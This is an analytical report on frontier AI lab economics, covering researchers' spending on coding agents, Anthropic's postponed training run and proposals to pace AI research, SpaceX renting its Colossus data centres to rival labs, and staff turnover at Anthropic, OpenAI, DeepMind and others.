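The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median had been a little over $600 in mid-August, so it roughly doubled every month. In October, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

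At $2,400 a day, a researcher uses about $880,000 worth of agents a year at list prices. OpenAI's actual cost must be lower, at around $130,000 for the chips if it resembles Anthropic's cost of serving customers, which is about 15% of revenue. But a lab that is short of chips could have sold that capacity, so the list price is closer to the revenue it gives up. If usage doubled every month for three more months, the annual figure would reach about $7 million, more than the $5 million of research compute per employee at Anthropic. Agents would be competing with experiments for the same chips long before then.

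### Whether agents make researchers less scarce

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers imply that losing 30% of its compute would hurt a team about as much as losing 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Both polls were small and hypothetical, but if researchers would rather have an agent than an engineer, the company presumably needs fewer engineers for the same work.

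The same researchers credited people with nearly all the important ideas. Those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra attributed every core idea to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex supplied key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety still attributed all the ideas they named to people. Agents also need supervision because work that looks finished may contain errors that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

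*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as many different tasks that are complements, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. More efficient AI does more of the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. If agents can do six days' worth of a ten-day project, the project still takes four days even if they finish their part instantly, so it goes at most 2.5 times as fast. The people who do the remaining work become more valuable, because their speed now limits the whole project.

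So far, research has sped up much less than the use of agents has grown. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, for a period starting in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the pace of improvement has increased by only about a sixth.

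METR, which evaluates AI models, sees a larger effect at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR would not be surprised by any pace between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

For now, agents make routine engineering less scarce and make compute and good research judgement scarcer. A lab with more agents has more ideas and code to test, but no more chips to test them on. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. How long human judgement will stay scarce is uncertain. One OpenAI researcher believed people were still better at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

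Elasticity also determines how far agents could speed up their own development. If compute and labour are substitutes, better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better methods. Progress could then keep accelerating without new chips, provided φ + λ in the formula above is greater than 1. If compute and labour are complements, a fixed supply of experimental compute eventually holds back even an unlimited number of AI researchers. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if φ alone were greater than 1, but in that case a fixed human staff could achieve the same thing, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. By thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, having AI improve AI is central to the company's business plan, and it expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

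### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Anthropic is the only source for the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

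The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later in the median result. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The result is so small mainly because, in the model, researchers keep running experiments during the delay, with help from existing versions of Claude. The model also uses effective compute to set the point at which AI can do a given kind of work (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a later run with better methods can make up for some of the lost time. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, six weeks of research make the same training run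 about 30% more effective. If they improve threefold, the gain is 13%.

OpenAI's recent history supports this picture. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, a lab can make a lot of progress between pretraining runs. The August episode also suggests that a lab would soon put chips reserved for a postponed run to other uses.

A delay could set a lab back further if pretraining is becoming more productive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of pretraining loss that shows a marked acceleration over the past year or so, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Researchers would also have to wait for the next large run to confirm methods that only work at scale. The estimate of two to three days covers only the postponed run, not the loss of more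 than 100 people from capabilities research, which could matter more if experienced researchers are hard to replace with chips.

Restrictions on using new AI models in research have a larger effect in the same forecasting model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if it did this for every model, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. A waiting period holds back the AI labour that does the research with every new model, but the effect is limited because researchers can use the previous model,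 which is only slightly worse.

Another proposal is to cap the share of a lab's compute that goes into capabilities research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, because it would slow research immediately. A lab could still use the remaining chips for customers or safety work. To enforce a cap, a regulator would need a more detailed breakdown of compute than Anthropic's prospectus provides, and a rule for classifying experiments as capabilities or safety research.

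## Why a lab rents its computing capacity to rivals

SpaceX built its Colossus data centres to train and run Grok, but by the third quarter of 2026 its AI division earned most of its revenue by renting them out, mainly to a competitor. Renting makes sense when a rival will pay more to use a chip than the owner could earn by using it. It is harder to judge what a chip is worth for training future models, which earn no revenue until the lab finishes them.

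### The contracts

The deal SpaceX and Anthropic announced in May 2026 covered only Colossus 1, but the final agreements were larger. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June before the company sold shares to the public, Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips across both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Colossus 1 has about 220,000 chips, so the other 105,000 or so must be at the newer site. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity.

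Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up three years of payments, but neither company had committed for that long. According to the original prospectus, which Willison quoted, either company could leave with 90 days' notice. Under the June amendment, they could give notice only after the first three months, so the firm commitment was about six months. At the full price, that would cost $7.5 billion, a sixth of the total.

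*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He was probably describing the minimum term, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. He left out that the contract runs until 2029 if neither side cancels it. He also wrote on X that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the press release, and SpaceX did not mention one when it described the contracts in its prospectus. Such a clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act in less than 90 days, since SpaceX can already cancel for any reason with 90 days' notice.

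Google signed a similar contract in June for about 110,000 chips, with better protection against delays. Particle News (2026) reports that if SpaceX missed a 30 September deadline and the month's grace period that followed, Google could cancel or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. A third customer, Reflection AI, began paying $150 million a month in July, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026).

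Anthropic then rented much more. It signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October, according to *马斯克承认 AI 研发落后对手* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its monthly bill will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

| Customer | Chips | Full monthly fee | Period | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
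| Anthropic, May terms | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2026–May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic, amended terms | – | About $3.1 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026–June 2029 | 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | – | $150 million | July 2026–May 2029 | – |

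If Anthropic gave notice as soon as each initial period ended, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum in its prospectus.

The New York Times put Google's payments at about $800 million a month instead of $920 million. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) could not explain the difference. SpaceX may have delivered fewer chips than planned. At the contract price, $800 million a month would pay for about 96,000 chips.

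### What a chip earns

A company that owns a chip can't get its money back by leaving the chip idle, so the purchase price should not affect what it does next. It should consider the opportunity cost, the value of the best use it gives up. Renting pays if

*rent − extra running costs > revenue from the lab's own use + the chip's value to future models*

Early estimates of the rent were too high. In *Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival*, Harmon (2026) divided the monthly fee by 220,000 chips and got about $5,700 per chip per month, or $7.78 an hour, roughly twice what Amazon's cloud charged for an H100 on demand. SpaceX later disclosed that the contract covered 325,000 chips, which lowers the rent to about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour.

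Even the lower figure overstates the price of the computing power. If each chip at Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Anthropic rented around 560,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $3 an hour each. Google pays about $8,360 per chip per month, but its chips are probably all new. Even after adjusting for that, it pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, 50% more than Anthropic. Anthropic may have got a discount for taking the older site, which was hard to use for the largest training runs.

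Almost all of the rent from an otherwise idle chip is a gain. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, estimates that electricity for the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 would cost about $160 million a year from the grid, or $90 million from the site's own gas turbines. Colossus 1 provides a little over half of the computing power in the May contract, so its share of the rent is about $8 billion a year. Grid electricity would cost about 2% of that. Before SpaceX published the price, Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, expected the deal to bring in only $3–4 billion a year. He told Fortune that it would still produce a cash profit of more than $2.5 billion, because SpaceX had already paid for the data centre.

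Renting out a chip that SpaceX was already using makes financial sense only if the rent exceeds the revenue the chip was bringing in. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $818 million. With roughly 500,000 chips, that is about $545 per chip per month, a seventh of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Even this figure overstates the revenue SpaceX would lose by renting, because X's advertising sales hardly depend on these chips and SpaceX would have given up its least useful chips first.

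Anthropic could afford the rent because it earned much more from each chip. In the first half of 2026 it took in $6.84 for every dollar it spent serving its models. If SpaceX's chips cost twice as much as Anthropic's average for the same work, a dollar of rent would still bring in $3.42. Both companies could therefore gain from the deal.

The effect on future Grok models is harder to price. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's share under the May contract and the 280,000 or so that Google was due to receive would leave SpaceX about 560,000. (Epoch AI's estimate that 1.1 million remained after the Anthropic deal seems to subtract only Colossus 1.)

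Mertens and colleagues' equation predicts that cutting training compute to 40% of its former level lowers a score of 80% to about 74%. SpaceX could have made up for this by raising its model FLOP utilisation from the reported 11% to about 28%, still well below the 40% that good training runs reach. The calculation assumes that SpaceX would otherwise have used all its chips to train Grok, which it wasn't doing. But it also leaves out the experiments researchers could have run on the extra chips and the risk that customers might lose confidence in Grok.

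The expansion requires SpaceX to give up more computing power. If Anthropic pays the same price per unit as in May, $3.1 billion a month rents about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, as much as both sites together held in the middle of the year. SpaceX would have to build more capacity to supply that much and keep training Grok.

### How the rent changed decisions inside SpaceX

In 2025, xAI used less than half of the computing capacity at Colossus. Several executives wanted to rent out the rest to recover some of the cost, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached xAI in April 2026. The New York Times reported this on 23 November 2026, based on internal messages and people familiar with the matter, according to IT之家.

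Once SpaceX was renting out chips, it could put a price on every chip its own engineers used. In August Musk briefly renamed a group chat with hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He shared data showing SpaceX behind its rivals, warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was struggling could lose their job, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. Some engineers had to post weekly reports in the chat to justify their use of expensive chips, and Musk asked about chip use in weekly meetings. He also focused more on how SpaceX could charge people for Grok.

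Musk told employees that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, according to IBTimes UK. This rule makes sense for chips that serve customers or sit idle. It is a poor way to judge research, because experiments earn nothing when they are run. Anthropic puts most of its compute into research and training, even though customers would pay for more of it. If SpaceX followed the rule strictly, it would rent out nearly all its chips and stop training Grok. It did not do that, so Musk presumably meant the rule partly to put pressure on his engineers.

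SpaceX cut projects that were less related to its main models. In September it closed its AI companions project, which offered animated characters that users could talk to. In the autumn it moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a project with Tesla to train Grok to do office work. Early work on the project had included teaching the AI to play the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends*. Musk was dissatisfied with the team's progress, and Tesla engineers on the project moved to work on Grok's core models and programming abilities.

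In November, SpaceX then broke up the team of about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, a tool for generating images and video. Mike Nicolls, the head of SpaceX's AI division, wrote in an internal memo that the change would align the organisation and its resources with its main business priorities. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that around 60 people had lost their jobs within a week. IBTimes UK, following the New York Times, says SpaceX disbanded a team of 60, but says only that some employees were laid off. SpaceX has not announced an end to the product.

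There is no direct evidence that SpaceX made these cuts to free chips for tenants. Generating video takes a lot of computing, so the team's work must have looked expensive compared with the rent the same chips could earn. But the engineers from Digital Optimus went to work on Grok, which suggests that SpaceX was also concentrating its staff on the models where it most needed to catch up.

Musk did not dispute the messages and wrote on X that the newspaper was "posting the obvious" as news. He had been as open with employees of Cursor, the programming company SpaceX bought in August. On the day the purchase closed, he told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

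### Idle chips, a share sale and a second business

The low use of Colossus in 2025, with a reported utilisation of 11%, is the best evidence that SpaceX rented out chips because it could not use them well. The technical trouble in linking Colossus 1 to the newer sites also supports this. Weak demand for Grok probably contributed. Alderson suggests that SpaceX had built for more users than Grok attracted, which left spare capacity for inference as well as training.

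Technical problems can explain why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 first, but not why it also rented out newer chips. A third of the chips in Anthropic's first contract must have been at Colossus 2. *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* (Saleem, 2026) notes that Reflection AI is also renting at Colossus 2 and gets GB300s, which are among SpaceX's newest chips.

SpaceX's share sale in June gave it a reason to sign quickly. Its AI segment had lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, calculates that the contracts with Anthropic and Google could together bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. Investors could also see that SpaceX could earn money from its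 data centres even if Grok never caught up.

Google is a major shareholder in SpaceX and gains if the shares rise. Alderson raises this as a possible motive for Google to help, but he also points out that chips were extremely scarce. Google told reporters that it needed temporary extra computing capacity because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, had been unexpectedly strong. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already told investors that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if the company could have met demand. Musk may also have had a personal motive. Axios noted that the Anthropic deal let him hurt Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom he was fighting in court.

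The share sale can't explain what happened afterwards. Anthropic's monthly bill is set to reach about two and a half times the amount in the May contract, and the two companies were still amending their agreements in October. By then renting had become a large business. SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. The purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok also added revenue, so the rent was not the only reason for the improvement.

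SpaceX also kept expanding its computing capacity, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to get rid of surplus chips. Its capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. In November it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas.

SpaceX's main advantage is speed. It says it brought the first part of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, a month faster than Colossus 1, while the industry typically takes about two years to open a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately. The premium should shrink as other companies finish their own data centres.

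It is too early to tell whether renting out the chips will be profitable over their lifetime. Alderson estimates that the first two contracts would repay the construction cost of about $40 billion in 18 months, before running costs and depreciation, but both customers could leave much sooner. CNA reported that the AI division's capital spending in the third quarter was $16.4 billion, more than twice its revenue. SpaceX is spending its rental income, and much more, on capacity for which it will have to find customers in later years.

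SpaceX explains the rentals by saying it can move chips between tenants and its own models as needed. In its June filing, it said it had enough capacity for both and was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Ludlow reports that its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, has said the company has not given up on Grok. The continued construction supports this account. Musk's orders to justify every use of a chip fit this account less well, because they suggest that researchers no longer had as much compute as they wanted.

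SpaceX's motives probably mattered at different times. Idle chips made the first deal easy, and the approaching share sale made it urgent. The high rent then gave SpaceX a reason to offer newer chips and build more, which it might not have done if Grok had earned as much per chip as Claude.

### What Anthropic gained and what it risks

Before the deal, Anthropic counted use at peak hours more heavily against its subscribers' limits. Peak hours were 1 pm to 7 pm British time, when Europeans and Americans were both at work. Alderson writes that the SpaceX capacity allowed Anthropic to reverse these restrictions and eased the daily shortage, though its service was still unreliable.

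Anthropic soon became SpaceX's largest customer. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). That share is about $5.0 billion, or two thirds of the AI division's revenue. Anthropic reported spending the same amount on compute under short-term commitments that quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of that compute.

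Amodei said he was satisfied with the quality of the rented compute and wanted to continue, according to the Turkish broadcaster TGRT Haber's *Elon Musk itiraf etti*. Musk told the DealBook Summit in November that Anthropic was very likely to stay and might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). Ten gigawatts would be almost six times SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September. Anthropic has not committed to this expansion.

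The cancellation clause could leave Anthropic short of computing capacity. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace what it lost. By comparison, its 2025 deal with Google for more than a gigawatt was due to take about 14 months to deliver. Anthropic could try to rent elsewhere in the meantime but might not find that much capacity at any price. Customers would probably face tighter usage limits again, as they did in the spring.

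SpaceX has a strong reason not to cancel the deal, which provides about a third of its revenue. That could change if Grok improved enough to earn more per chip than Anthropic pays, and Anthropic would then lose chips just as it faced a stronger competitor. Musk has also said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, when Anthropic would find few other chips to rent. Personal relations are another risk, since Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months before the deal (Krietzberg, 2026, *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*).

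The clause also protects Anthropic, which can leave SpaceX with 90 days' notice from 2027. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon their minimum amounts even if it doesn't need the capacity. For a company that can't predict its demand a year ahead, the freedom to leave may be worth a higher monthly price. The clause also leaves SpaceX with much of the risk that demand for AI will fall. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that customers could leave as soon as cheaper compute became available.

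### Other companies with chips to spare

Meta may be the next AI developer to rent chips to a competitor. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites July 2026 reports that it was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years. That is about $417 million a month, a third of what Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. At SpaceX's price per unit of computing power, that amount would rent about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of what Meta had running at the end of 2025. Meta could probably spare that much capacity without giving up much of its research.

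Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent chips to Anthropic while developing their own models, but they run cloud businesses and build much of their capacity for outside customers. Google rents from SpaceX while it supplies Anthropic. Google has promised Anthropic capacity for years ahead and can't simply take it back when demand for its own products rises. SpaceX built Colossus mainly for its own models and looked for tenants later.

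OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, so they could rent out spare capacity only by subletting it, if their suppliers allowed that. Anthropic might want to sublet if its sales fell, because it can't cancel most of its large contracts. But if demand for AI fell across the industry, other labs would probably need less capacity too.

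## How many researchers leave each lab, and where they go

Anthropic probably loses about a tenth of its staff each year, and OpenAI about a fifth. Google DeepMind still hires more researchers than it loses, but by a much smaller margin than in 2023. The labs publish very little about departures, so these estimates are based on data from firms that collect public career profiles.

### Three ways to measure turnover

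A lab's retention rate is the share of people hired in a given period who still work there after a set time, often two years. It directly measures how long people stay, but with a delay. A two-year rate published in 2025 covers only people who joined by 2023, and a lab founded in 2025 won't have one until 2027.

The hires-to-exits ratio is the number of people who join a lab divided by the number who leave in the same period. It is more current, but it depends as much on growth as on departures. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. One doubles in size, so it has to hire 1,100 people and its ratio is 11 to 1. The other grows by 10%, which takes only 200 hires, and its ratio is 2 to 1. Yet both labs lost 10% of their researchers. With both rates as shares of the staff at the start of the year, the general formula is:

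*hires-to-exits ratio = 1 + growth rate ÷ exit rate*

The flow ratio between two labs compares how many people moved in each direction. It comes closest to showing which employer people prefer, but it is biased towards the smaller lab. If one lab has three times the staff of another and 1% of each lab's people move to the other, the smaller lab gains three people for every one it loses. The ratio also doesn't show how many people moved, so 8 to 1 could mean 80 people against 10 or 8 against 1.

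### Retention and flows in 2025

In widely quoted figures from May 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta's retention rate covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI lab separately. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

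Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in staff retention could be a difference of two people. Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*). The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*), so the group was probably around 100 people. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, and its retention rate is 13 points lower than Anthropic's, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

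The 80% retention figure also covers only a tiny part of Anthropic's current staff. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that the company had 4,747 employees in June 2026, up from about 1,900 a year earlier. If so, nearly two thirds of its current staff joined after June 2025, and nobody can calculate their two-year retention before the second half of 2027.

SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%. It has no new retention rates for the labs, but Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80% works out to a loss of about 11% a year, so Anthropic seems to lose people about as fast as those companies lose engineers. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic figure covers recent hires in all kinds of jobs, while the 9% figure covers engineers regardless of length of service.

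SignalFire's 2025 report also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. If these are raw counts of people, company size explains part of the difference. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and Anthropic had 300, so if the same share of staff had left each company for the other, the ratio would have been 2.6 to 1. Most of the remaining gap must come from Anthropic's faster hiring or from people preferring to work there.

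Direct moves between labs make up a small part of hiring. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, ranked the employers that three labs recruit from. Google and Meta came first and second for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither lab was among the other's main sources. OpenAI also recruits heavily from Apple. More than 400 former Apple employees work there, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. DeepMind's largest source is transfers from elsewhere in Google.

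### Zeki Data's analysis of 20,900 people

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. It excluded managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff, so its figures represent the people who develop models more closely than SignalFire's do.

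The table compares Zeki's figures with SignalFire's. The third column shows the two-year loss spread evenly over both years. The last column gives the exit rate, calculated from Zeki's ratio and growth rate using the formula above.

| Lab | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Yearly loss implied by retention | Hires per exit (Zeki) | Yearly growth since 2022 (Zeki) | Yearly loss implied by ratio and growth |
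|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | – | – |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the two methods give roughly the same results, even though they cover different jobs and years. Anthropic's ratio is nearly four times OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic grew faster. If Anthropic had grown at OpenAI's rate and lost the same 7% of its staff, its ratio would have been about 14 to 1.

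The two methods give different results for DeepMind, probably because the growth rate is an average since 2022, while the ratio covers a single quarter of 2026 that was only about half over when Zeki compiled its data. If DeepMind is now growing by 12% a year, a ratio of 2 to 1 means that 12% of its researchers leave each year, the same share that SignalFire's older rate implies.

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures had been about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023, and Nolan presents the fall as a sign that the lab is losing its appeal. But with 12% of researchers leaving each year, that ratio would mean DeepMind was growing by about 130% a year, which is hard to believe for a lab that size. Google merged its other main AI lab, Google Brain, with DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted transferred staff as new hires, the 12 to 1 ratio is much too high. Slower hiring could also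 explain most of the later decline.

Zeki has stronger evidence of a decline in DeepMind's hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and most of the lost share went to Mistral and Anthropic. Part of the fall reflects increased hiring by other employers. If total hiring in the region rose by 23% a year, the rate Zeki found across the sector, DeepMind's hiring there fell by about 30% over the whole period.

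Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, possibly to start-ups, universities or companies outside AI. Anthropic was hiring so quickly that it would probably have taken a large share of those who left even if they had no preference for it.

Zeki also reported that specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. It described this as a net loss, but the percentages don't show that the number of specialists fell. If two people joined for every one who left, then for every 100 departures DeepMind lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31, so it had more of them even though their share of the staff may have fallen.

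SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) puts Anthropic in a group with OpenAI and Meta that hired engineers two to three times as fast as it lost them, whereas Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is 22 to 1. SignalFire counted a broader range of engineers, but that can hardly explain the gap. Zeki's ratio is much easier to believe, because at Anthropic's growth rate, a ratio of 3 to 1 would mean that about 76% of its staff left every year, which is incompatible with SignalFire's own finding that 80% stayed for two years.

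### Departures from xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. By May, more than 50 researchers and engineers had left, including the people who led work on programming and on Grok's voice features. At least 11 went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, according to a report by The Information that Infobae summarised. There is no reliable figure for how many researchers xAI had, so the share who left is unclear. Fifty departures would be 5% of a staff of 1,000 or 25% of a staff of 200.

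A count of everyone who left xAI would be misleading. In September 2025 the company cut about 500 data annotators, who label material for training models. The count would therefore show a far bigger loss that month than in the spring of 2026, when xAI lost some of its research leaders. Any count for late 2026 will also include the reported November job cuts at Grok Imagine.

### The co-founders of Thinking Machines

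*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. Several of her colleagues later returned to OpenAI, and four co-founders left Thinking Machines within about a year.

| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines | Next employer | Since then |
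|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Late 2025 | Meta | Reportedly leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Left OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI, reportedly | – |

In January, Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team at Mira Murati's startup, returned to OpenAI with Zoph and Metz, and reports the next day named at least two more researchers who were leaving (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. The startup was preparing at the time to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion. It had also been hiring, from xAI among others, so it may not have shrunk.

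Zoph's exit is hard to classify. Murati told staff that she had dismissed him over his conduct. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. Simo also said the hiring had been in the works for weeks. A database of career profiles would record only that he changed employer. He would appear in it several times because he left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, went back, and then left again.

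Anthropic has kept its founders much longer. All seven belong to the company through which they will control 50.1% of Anthropic's votes on most matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### DeepMind's senior departures

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the development of Gemini and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, left DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper announced he was joining Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

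Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years at Google. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left with him to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. On the same afternoon Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control of the lab to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations. A count of departures would not include Hassabis, because he still works for the group. Zeki's figures exclude executives, so they may leave out Dean as well.

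Google's shares fell by as much as 7% on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves. *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Hassabis's reply that DeepMind has "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. Zeki's figures support him on headcount, because DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left.

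Of the 29 authors Zeki tracked from the 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind. That is about 11% a year over five years, close to the 12% that SignalFire's retention rate implies for DeepMind as a whole, though Nolan describes the losses as heavy. The team's losses stand out because Jumper, Adler and Pritzel went to the same rival within a short time.
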